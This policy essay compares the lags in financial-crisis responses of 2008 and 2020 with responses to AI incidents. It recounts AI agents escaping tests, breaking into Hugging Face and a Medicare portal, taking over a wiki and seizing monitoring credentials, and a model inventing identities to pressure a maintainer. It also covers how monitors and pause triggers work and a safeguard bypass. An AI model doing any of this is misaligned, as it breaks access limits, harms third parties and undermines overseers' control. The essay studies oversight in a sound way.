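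Ramzanali distinguishes a bust within the technology industry from a crash of the whole economy. The dot-com bust was mostly the first kind, yet 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs and the Nasdaq stock index fell 80 percent. A fall of similar size now could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. He thinks the way companies finance AI could spread the losses further. Chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then buy from them, so trouble at one developer would reduce both its suppliers' sales and the value of their investments. Some of the debt is also hard to see. A separate legal entity holds the debt for Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana, which keeps it off Meta's books, and similar arrangements account for at least $120 billion across the industry.

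For Danielsson, the important question is who holds the debt. If bondholders, insurers or pension funds hold it, the losses are painful but stay with them. If banks hold it, lending and payments suffer, and a central bank has a reason to step in. A lender of last resort could keep sound banks open through such a crash, but it could not find customers for a half-empty data center, and a loan to an insolvent owner would only postpone the loss.

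Ramzanali wants Congress to refuse to bail out AI companies or the financial firms that lose money on them. If it does give any relief, he wants it to demand something for the public in return, such as an ownership stake. He told Justin Hendrix in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) that the usual reason for rescuing a bank does not apply to AI companies, because there is no such thing as a bank run on OpenAI or Anthropic.

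Creditors can run on an AI company even though it takes no deposits, as they did on Bear Stearns. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has $14 billion of debt, with nearly a third due in 2026, and took in only $5 billion in 2025. It and similar companies borrow against their chips, which would lose value in the same crash that made lenders nervous. If lenders refused to renew those loans, CoreWeave could run out of cash quickly. The damage to everyone else would come through its lenders, so this risk is a better reason to watch them than to rescue CoreWeave.

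### Whether safety alarms could win a federal backstop

Some critics suspect that AI companies will be rescued another way. In a September 2026 essay on Savage Minds, a writer argues that warnings of catastrophe prepare the public for government guarantees of the industry's debts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just warned that a "rogue swarm" could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. The essayist says private companies are close to the limit of what they can borrow. AI bond sales had reached $266 billion that year, and several of the largest cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in. The essayist thinks voters would never accept a bailout of a failing industry but might pay to secure a strategic one, through government contracts, energy subsidies, protection from lawsuits or loan guarantees.

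OpenAI's chief financial officer mentioned loan guarantees, and the backlash was immediate. Ramzanali worries less about a direct payment to a company than about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced contracts. He points out that states already give up billions in tax revenue for data centers.

The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the alarms themselves. The essayist allows that the executives may be sincere and the danger real, and its convenience for borrowers does not make it less real. Amodei's requests do not fit the theory well either. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that he had asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Slower development would make it harder to earn the revenue that lenders are waiting for.

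A company could ask for a slowdown and a subsidy together, so officials should judge the warning and the request for money separately. A loan guarantee for a data center does nothing to stop a rogue agent, and a company that asks for one in the name of safety should have to explain what the money would make safer. One exception is a bankrupt developer, which might lay off the people who guard its models' weights while its creditors try to sell the weights. A government could reasonably pay the guards for a few weeks and still let the shareholders and lenders take their losses.

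### Harm that money cannot stop

An attack on the power grid or on payments starts as physical or digital damage, and money pays for the repairs. Fear may follow, because creditors in a nervous market can take a missing payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent. Danielsson gives the example of a hypothetical attack on October 1, 2008, about two weeks after Lehman failed. An outage that would have been a costly nuisance on a calm day would have deepened the panic. An attacker can watch market prices for signs of stress and strike when they appear. The central bank would then need to lend urgently, but its loans have to travel through the payment systems that the attacker has disabled.

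Money does little to stop an agent that has escaped its developer's control. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had likely carried it out until July 20, according to its technical report on the incident. A loan would not have helped it find out sooner. OpenAI needed good records of what its agents had done, people who could interpret them and a way to cut off the agents' access.

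Brunnermeier also cites a test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that August, in which the models had internet access and their cyber safeguards were switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. In the worst episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused.

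None of the conditions that a lender of last resort depends on hold once people have downloaded a dangerous open-weight model. Nobody has a complete list of who holds it. A government could offer to buy the copies back, as some have done with guns, but a holder could take the money and keep a copy.

### What could take the place of unlimited money

Governments could prepare other resources to release in an emergency. Software patches come closest to dollars, because anyone can copy a finished fix at almost no cost. But nobody can stockpile a fix for a flaw that nobody has found, like the one OpenAI's models exploited. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Somebody has to write, test and install a fix for each one, sometimes on machines that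 must stop running during the installation. The scarce resources are skilled people's time and permission to interrupt a service. Governments could arrange both in advance by paying the people who maintain widely used software and agreeing with hospitals and power companies on when they may shut systems down.

Early access to a capable model gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers do. Mythos Preview went to a limited group of companies through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative, according to Arab News' *Central banks face AI-driven systemic risk*. The Savage Minds essayist puts the group at roughly 40 organizations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Most other banks had to prepare without access to the model. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned on April 14 that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to *Artificial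 intelligence and financial stability* (2026). The essayist reports that Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries and central banks, and that the European Central Bank gave 110 banks until October 31 to submit plans against AI-enabled attacks. PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* describes a concern that limited access had put financial systems outside the United States at a disadvantage.

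This kind of access is scarce largely by choice. Anthropic could have admitted more organizations, but each one would have raised the risk of misuse or a leak. Access also loses its value quickly. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions give governments a few months that they should use to build stronger defenses. If that is right, giving access to 40 organizations while everyone else waits is a poor use of the time.

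The Fed also controls its own dollars, whereas a private company controlled access to Mythos. Arab News reports that the Pentagon had designated that company a supply-chain risk. Brunnermeier suggests that no AI model should reach the public until supervisors have a more capable one. That would give governments a reserve of their own, but Danielsson thinks they generally cannot build models that match the leading ones, so they would still depend on the companies.

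Computing power is scarce, and nobody can build a data center in a weekend. Defenders would need chips to run models that search code for flaws or trace an attack, and everyone else might want the same chips at the same time. Keeping chips idle for an emergency is expensive. It would be cheaper to pay cloud companies in advance for the right to take over capacity that ordinary customers use. Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn data centers stranded by an AI crash into a public cloud. That cloud could also serve as an emergency reserve, but only if the crash came before the emergency.

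Spare manual capacity means people and equipment that can keep a service going when the automated system fails. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked. Several central banks maintain emergency cash capacity for such failures. Brunnermeier warns that as people stop using cash, the ATMs, depots and delivery networks disappear, and nobody can rebuild them quickly during an attack. Skills decay too, so he proposes a separate trading venue without AI, partly to keep human traders in practice. Without one, he thinks, officials could not safely switch off trading AI, because human traders could not replace its buying and selling.

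Banks may need a similar fallback for AI models. By 2024 three providers supplied 44 percent of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms used, up from 18 percent in 2022. Brunnermeier wants central banks to run stress tests in which a widely used model fails or its maker abruptly withdraws it, to find out whether banks could switch to a rival or go back to an older version. Maintaining that ability costs money every year, and a bank that has let it lapse cannot restore it on the day the model stops working.

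## The delay between warning signs and action

A reserve of any kind helps only if officials accept in time that they need it, and in past crises they have often been slow to do so. In 1948, the economist Milton Friedman divided the delay in government attempts to steady the economy into three parts: the time it takes to recognize a need for action, the time between recognizing it and acting, and the time before the action has an effect.

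The recognition lag is the time from the first usable warning signs until decision makers accept that there is an emergency. The decision lag runs from then until they have chosen a response and have the authority to carry it out. The implementation lag is the time the response then needs to take effect. Each lag has its own remedies. New legal powers, for example, can shorten the decision lag but not the recognition lag.

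Friedman thought the lags were a reason to rely less on officials' judgment. By the time a measure takes effect, the economy may have changed so much that the measure does harm, so he wanted taxes and spending to adjust automatically.

### The lags of 2007 and 2008

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer price their American mortgage securities. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another for more than a few days. Two days before the freeze, the Fed had left interest rates unchanged and named inflation as its main concern. After the freeze, it recognized the shortage of cash in about a week. It supplied extra cash to the markets almost at once, and on August 17 it cut the interest rate on its own loans to banks and lengthened their terms.

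The Fed took four months to create its first new lending facility. Banks were avoiding the discount window because other banks might take borrowing there as a sign of weakness. Fed staff had worked on a plan to auction loans instead, so that many banks would borrow together and none would stand out, but officials put it aside in the autumn when markets calmed. They announced the Term Auction Facility on December 12 and the first $20 billion reached banks eight days later, so nearly all of the delay was in deciding to act.

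Officials took much longer to act on the losses behind the shortage of cash. Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders on September 18, 2008, three days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion on September 20. Congress approved the money on October 3, and the Treasury paid the first of it into banks on October 28. The recognition lag, measured from the freeze of August 2007, was about 13 months, the decision lag was 15 days and the implementation lag was 25 days.

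Thirteen months probably overstates the recognition lag, because some officials had accepted the danger earlier but waited to ask Congress for help, thinking it would refuse until the damage was obvious. They had some reason to think so, since the House of Representatives at first voted the request down even after Lehman had failed. If they had asked in the spring of 2008 and Congress had refused, the refusal might also have frightened markets.

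### What the Fed's transcripts show

The Fed publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, so researchers can see what policymakers were thinking as the crisis approached. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used the transcripts in *Seeing Like the Fed* to ask why the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, was so slow to see the crisis coming. They read important passages closely and used topic modeling, a computer method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic.

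The study found that the Federal Reserve's policy committee discussed falling house prices, subprime mortgages and the securities made from those mortgages, but rarely connected them. It attributes this to the members' shared training in macroeconomics, which at that time dealt mostly with growth, inflation and employment and covered little about banks. An economist with that training who saw rising foreclosures would naturally ask how much a fall in home building would subtract from growth, and the answer was reassuring. The same economist would leave it to others to ask who held the securities and with how much borrowed money. Members also tended to interpret troubling facts positively. An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), found that the committee was still unaware of the problem as late as December 2007.

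An analysis on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, found a similar gap in the Fed's public documents. The Fed published 1,000 to 1,500 documents a year, and very few dealt with risks to the whole financial system. Between 1998 and 2008, only 12 of 14,253 documents mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had led the New York Fed to organize a private rescue.

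The obvious objection to criticizing the Fed's delay is hindsight. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were also told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely all along than those who were not. Anyone who reads the Fed's transcripts today knows which of the dozens of worries in them mattered. Even counting how often the Fed mentioned particular securities depends on knowing that those securities caused the trouble. The committee also had reasons to be calm, since the stock market crash of 1987 and the panic of 1998 had both passed without a recession.

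The objection weakens the claim that the danger was obvious, but it doesn't refute the study. At the December 2007 meeting, Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, had the same information as everyone else in the room and said that a credit crunch and a recession had become real possibilities. The staff still forecast that the economy would avoid a recession. The committee also left interest rates unchanged on September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman failed, when the warning signs were clear.

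The transcripts are better evidence that the committee was slow than that its training was the cause. They contain no comparison group of policymakers with different training, so the committee might have been just as slow without training in macroeconomics. Yellen was a macroeconomist and still saw the danger, which suggests that the training made it harder to see but not impossible.

### When the cause was visible

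The Fed moved much faster in March 2020. It cut interest rates on March 3, revived the first of its 2008 lending programs on March 17 and announced its purchases of corporate bonds on March 23, about two weeks after the market for government bonds began to seize up. Officials could see why businesses were short of cash without piecing together scattered evidence, because governments were ordering them to close. They also worried less about rewarding recklessness, since the companies had not caused the pandemic.

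The Fed benefited from a visible cause and from being able to reuse programs it had designed in 2008. Some recognition lag remained. Doctors in China had noticed the new disease in December 2019, but the American stock market reached a record high on February 19. The implementation lag was also long. The Fed did not buy its first individual corporate bonds under the new program until June, although the announcement had already achieved most of the program's effect.

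### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 left enough dated records to measure the same lags in AI. Neither did enough harm to count as an AI emergency. The first was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test.

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
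| Around May 26 | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Testing continues |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find an unauthorized user with administrator control of a shared software service | They take the service offline, repair it and resume cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
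| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown intruder | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Evidence links the agents to the attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |
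| July 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |

The recognition lag was 55 days measured from late May, 23 days from the June 27 alert and 15 days from July 5. June 27 is the fairest starting point, because by then responders knew that the agents were communicating and using the shared service to move around the network. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and on July 29 it shut down another version from the same family.

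OpenAI recognized a problem on July 5 but thought it was a damaged software service. Other people in the company had seen agents cooperating through that service, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that this was happening. Like the Fed's committee, they had several of the relevant facts but had not connected them.

Even the final step depended on an exchange between the two companies. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's responders had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had taken but not who it was, while OpenAI had records of the intruder but didn't know about the theft.

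Nearly everything public about the missed signs comes from OpenAI, which admits that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out a useful outside investigation of the behavior of about 1,200 agents. But OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. That period began after the decisions of June 27 and July 5. Judging the June decision fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts that month were harmless.

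### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* has the best chronology and draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

By August 12, 54 days after the incident, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally, having reviewed billions of agent runs. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by email 29 days later, on September 10. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

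The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, at 5:26 that afternoon. The portal was offline by 6:00. The portal had been open to the same kind of intrusion for 88 days, and Services Australia closed it within a few hours of confirming the flaw.

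News of the incident also moved slowly within the government. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute all learned of it on September 19, nine days after the email. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for a data breach, since there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal records. But a scale for measuring lost data could not reflect how serious it was that a private company's AI system had entered a government computer without anyone intending it. No one mentioned the AI Safety Institute until a minister's representative texted to ask whether anyone had told it.

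By then OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident and had gone looking for similar cases because of it, so the two recognition lags don't show whether the company was getting faster at recognizing incidents. They also cover only incidents that have been discovered, and those still undiscovered will have longer lags.

### Automatic triggers

Automatic triggers, like the one Danielsson and Uthemann want for emergency lending, take effect without anyone having to be convinced. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, proposed one for recessions. Her trigger compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average in the previous year. If the difference reached half a percentage point, the government would start sending households money.

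The rule would have signaled a recession in early 2008, months before the committee of economists that officially dates American recessions announced, on December 1, that one had begun a year earlier. But in the summer of 2024 the rule signaled a recession again and the economy kept growing, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. Such a false alarm would have triggered payments that nobody needed, which is wasteful but bearable.

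Triggers also fail to go off when they should. A 1991 law requires US regulators to act against a bank as its capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below fixed levels. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. Depositors had withdrawn their money before the losses appeared in its accounts.

A trigger can make the danger worse. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when prices fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. Investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell as the limit approached. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule.

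OpenAI's new procedure is close to a trigger. Its monitoring system sends the most severe alerts to staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 staff looked for a reason to stop the test and found none, but under the new rule they would have needed a reason to let it continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack, although it designed that monitoring after studying the attack. The 30-minute rule is the more convincing improvement, because the company received alerts in June and July and carried on.

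The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous, and its monitor catches all ten but also flags one in a thousand harmless tasks. The monitor will raise about 1,010 alerts a day, and only one in a hundred will be real. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take about 500 hours a day. After dismissing a hundred false alerts, staff will find it easy to dismiss a real one. If the company responded only to the most extreme alerts, it would miss some of the ten dangerous tasks.

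False alarms matter less when a pause does little harm. OpenAI can tolerate many unnecessary pauses because it can restart a test the next day, but a hospital or power company that relies on an AI system would need stronger evidence before switching it off. The measurement used to decide on a pause also has to be one that the agents cannot alter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

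### Fixed reporting deadlines

The other common remedy is to require companies to report incidents within a set time. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

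A deadline of this kind would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit starting on August 12 would have brought the notice forward by 24 days, but the Australian government would still have waited about two months. A similar rule requires American banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. These rules shorten the decision lag but not the recognition lag. They may even lengthen the recognition lag, since the deadline never starts for a company that doesn't look through its records.

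OpenAI published its own disclosure deadlines on September 16. It aims to disclose simple cases to the public within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which the company may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Disclosure of an incident like the Medicare one could therefore still take as long as OpenAI thinks it needs.

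Another weakness is that a deadline applies only to events that fit its categories. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and that the company knew but did not disclose it, on the grounds that it was not a security incident. Three other developers, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

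METR's proposal deals with an earlier stage. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. A duty to review those logs on a schedule would cover the weeks before a company knows what has happened, and failing to review them would itself be a violation.

A short first notice followed by a fuller report would answer OpenAI's argument for waiting. It would also produce more mistaken reports, and government staff would have to be ready to read them. Australia is considering time-bound reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that it has set no rule or start date. If Australia adopts a rule, it will need an address for urgent reports that someone monitors overnight, because the attack on Hugging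 Face was over in three days.

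## Tools authorized in advance and tools improvised

Officials who recognize an emergency in time still need a lawful way to act on it. Some have a pre-authorized tool, with its legal basis, trigger and operator settled beforehand. Others improvise, designing a tool or finding a legal basis for it during the emergency. Most cases fall somewhere between, because officials may have only one or two of the three parts of preparation, which are a legal power, a drafted plan for using it, and staff who have practiced the operation.

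By 2008, federal law defined when the FDIC could take over a failing bank, and its staff had spent decades closing banks over weekends. On Friday, July 11, it took over IndyMac, a California mortgage lender with about $32 billion in assets, and on Monday it reopened the bank under its own management. Worried customers still lined up outside the branches because federal insurance did not cover all their deposits.

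Officials had the legal authority to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before they had a plan for doing so. On July 30, 2008, Congress passed a law that let the companies' regulator take them over without further approval from Congress. Swagel (2009), a former assistant Treasury secretary, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* that nobody had expected to use the power so soon. The Treasury first had to find out whether the companies were solvent. When outside analysts reported that both looked deeply insolvent, it had to persuade the regulator's own examiners, who found it hard to admit that firms they had long supervised had gone so wrong. The takeover came 39 days after the law passed.

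### The "Break the Glass" memo

For the banks, the Treasury had a plan but no law. After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if the whole banking system ran short of capital. It went through more than a dozen drafts by the end of April and became known as the "Break the Glass" plan. Brookings (2018) traces it to a request that Paulson made in February, before Bear Stearns fell. The memo had four options:

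- buy troubled mortgage securities from the banks;
- insure those securities against losses;
- buy shares in the banks, which would give them capital directly;
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default.

The planners had in mind a $500 billion fund. Outside economists expected American financial institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and the planners thought the fund, along with capital that banks raised privately, would roughly offset those losses.

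Every option needed an act of Congress, which the Treasury did not expect to get while the economy was still growing. Swagel found it even harder to imagine Congress creating the fund and leaving it unused until a crisis came. He and his colleagues thought they would get the money only when Paulson and Bernanke could truthfully say that the financial system was close to collapse.

To get the law in September, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress, and therefore the public, how bad things were. Families and companies then cut their spending at the same time, and Swagel thinks the way officials asked for the money must have contributed. He leaves the size of the effect to later research and admits that his paper will look defensive. But any government that has a plan without the legal authority to carry it out would face the same problem, because it would have to alarm the public to get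 that authority.

The memo did save some time, because the options were already familiar when the panic came. The Treasury sent Congress its proposal two days after Paulson and Bernanke first met congressional leaders. But nobody had worked out how to carry out a purchase. The Treasury wanted to buy mortgage securities through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices, and it had to design them while markets were falling. Congress made the design harder by requiring firms that sold securities to give the government warrants, which are rights to buy their shares. Each bid would therefore mix the value of a security with the value of the company selling it.

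The Dow Jones index lost 18 percent in the week after the law passed, and the Treasury switched to buying shares in banks. It could do this because buying shares had been an option since the spring and the law was broad enough to allow it. Critics suspected that Paulson had wanted to buy bank shares all along. Swagel denies this and says that House Republicans would never have voted for a proposal to buy part of the banking system.

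### An old law and a new guarantee

The Treasury had no plan for the run on money market funds and no obvious law to use against it. On September 16, 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent to Lehman, announced that its shares were worth less than the $1 investors had paid. Investors withdrew roughly $200 billion from money market funds between September 5 and 19, more than 7 percent of the money in them. The funds stopped buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to cover payroll and other routine bills, and companies began telling the Treasury that they might run out of cash.

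Treasury officials turned to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to defend the dollar's value. The law let the Treasury secretary, with the president's approval, deal in gold and foreign exchange, but also in "other instruments of credit and securities". On September 19 the Treasury pledged up to $50 billion from this fund to guarantee money market funds that paid a fee.

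The Treasury's $50 billion guarantee of money market funds took three days to arrange. Withdrawals slowed, and the Treasury paid no claims and collected about $1.2 billion in fees. But the $50 billion was less than 2 percent of the more than $3 trillion in the funds, so the guarantee could not have covered a worst case on its own. Investors probably assumed the government would find more money if it had to.

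The haste led to mistakes. Banks complained, reasonably in Swagel's view, that their customers would move uninsured deposits into the newly guaranteed funds. The Treasury then limited the guarantee to money already in the funds on September 19. Fund managers had welcomed the program until they realized they would have to pay for it. Swagel writes that nearly every action the Treasury took had some side effect that it had not foreseen or had foreseen only imperfectly.

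Using a currency fund to guarantee savings stretched the fund's purpose, but nobody had much reason to challenge it in court, because the guarantee helped the people it applied to. Congress did object, and in the October 2008 law it barred the Treasury from using the fund this way again. In 2010 it also narrowed the Fed's emergency lending powers. It suspended its 2008 ban on guarantees for part of 2020.

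### Whether the 2008 programs made 2020 faster

The Fed revived several of its 2008 lending programs in March 2020, which may have made its response faster. Four of them allow a direct comparison between the two crises. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility lent to the large securities dealers that trade with the Fed. A second program lent to banks that bought assets from money market funds. The Commercial Paper Funding Facility bought short-term debt from the companies issuing it. The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, or TALF, lent to investors who bought securities made from car loans, student loans and similar debts.

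The table below counts days from the first day of stress. For 2020, that is March 9, when share prices plunged and the market for government bonds began to seize up. For 2008, it is September 15, the day of Lehman's bankruptcy, except for the loans to dealers, where it is March 10, when the run on Bear Stearns began.

| Program | Crisis | First stress to announcement | Announcement to first loan or purchase | Total |
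|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to securities dealers | 2008 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| | 2020 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Loans to protect money market funds | 2008 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | 2020 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Commercial paper purchases | 2008 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| | 2020 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| TALF | 2008 | 71 | 120 | 191 |
| | 2020 | 14 | 94 | 108 |

TALF was much faster in 2020 and commercial paper purchases were slightly faster, but the other two programs were slower. The Fed saved time mainly by deciding faster, announcing the commercial paper program 14 days sooner than in 2008 and TALF 57 days sooner. After the announcements, three of the four programs took longer to start than in 2008. The Fed announced the commercial paper program on March 17, 2020, but bought nothing until April 14, a wait of four weeks compared with less than three in 2008.

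Two things may explain the delay. The Fed still had the written design from 2008, but it had to rebuild much of the operation because it had closed its first commercial paper program in 2010. It had to set up a new company to do the buying and ask issuers to register again. Its staff were also launching many programs at once, mostly from home.

These results depend on the choice of starting dates. Investors had already begun to avoid some commercial paper in August 2007 because they worried about the mortgages behind it. The Fed took 425 days to announce its program if we count from August 9, 2007, when BNP Paribas froze some of its funds, compared with eight days in 2020. But officials in 2020 were also responding to a much more visible cause, so having a program to copy doesn't explain all of the improvement.

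The slow start in 2020 mattered little for financial markets. The commercial paper program held about $350 billion at its peak in the 2008 crisis and only about $4 billion in 2020, partly because companies could borrow from private investors again after the announcement. In most AI emergencies an announcement would do far less, and the time until somebody could carry out the measure would matter most. The programs left over from 2008 helped least in shortening that time.

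The programs that were new in 2020 show why comparing only old tools with new ones is misleading. The Main Street Lending Program was meant for mid-sized companies, which the Fed had not lent to in generations. The Fed published the program's terms on April 9, revised them after receiving more than 2,200 letters, and began buying loans on July 6, 88 days after it first published the terms. Banks had to make each loan and keep 5 percent of it, and many saw little reason to take part. The program bought about $17.5 billion of loans out of a possible $600 billion.

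On the same day in April, the Fed announced another new program, to lend to banks against the small-business loans they were making under the government's Paycheck Protection Program. It opened in seven days. The government had already guaranteed the loans, so the Fed did not need to judge the borrowers, and it routinely lends to banks. Both new and old tools started faster when they could rely on people and systems already at work than when officials had to build or rebuild them.

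### Arguments for and against preparing tools

Preparation saves decision time, as the 2020 announcements suggest. It also lets lawmakers debate limits when nobody is desperate, and spares officials from having to declare a catastrophe to get a law passed. Swagel's rule is that academics who want the government to "force" a bank to do something should name, in their next sentence, the section of the legal code that allows it. Planners who apply this rule before a crisis will at least learn which of their ideas the law does not allow.

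The usual objection to these tools is moral hazard, which worried the Treasury after Bear Stearns was rescued and its bondholders lost nothing. A tool can also make officials complacent. When the Fed began lending to securities dealers in March 2008, Treasury staff and many Wall Street economists thought this had removed the danger that another firm would suddenly collapse for lack of cash. Lehman failed six months later with the program still open, after many lenders had come to doubt that it was solvent.

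Tools authorized in advance also tend to be designed for the last crisis. In 2014 American regulators tried to prevent a repeat of 2008 by letting a money market fund charge investors a fee to leave, or temporarily stop withdrawals, if its easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. In March 2020 investors left fastest from the funds that were getting close to the 30 percent line, because they wanted to get their money out before the restrictions took effect. In 2023 regulators removed the link between the threshold and the restrictions.

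The worry that emergency tools encourage risk-taking applies less to many of the tools for AI emergencies than to bank rescues. A loan or guarantee rewards people who took a risk that went wrong. An order to switch off a model costs its developer money, so a developer who expects such an order has a reason to be more careful. The more serious danger is that a government able to stop any model within hours could use that power against a company it dislikes.

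### What American officials could order today

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an old law to take two AI models off the market within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and the widely available Fable 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, and R Street reports that it had disabled both models worldwide by midnight. The government lifted the restriction on June 30, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

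The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license to export something. Such letters take effect at once, without public comment. Just Security describes them as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department already had the procedure and the staff, but it improvised in applying them to AI.

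The law probably does not reach that far. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if someone "releases" it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or source code, so Anthropic has released nothing. The department's rules treat cloud computing as a service that the controls do not cover. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

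The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of what a model can do, providing that access starts to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, but the rules do not treat handing over the program as a transfer of technology. That seems the better reading of the current rules, although a court might defer to officials on national security.

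The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that turned up a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

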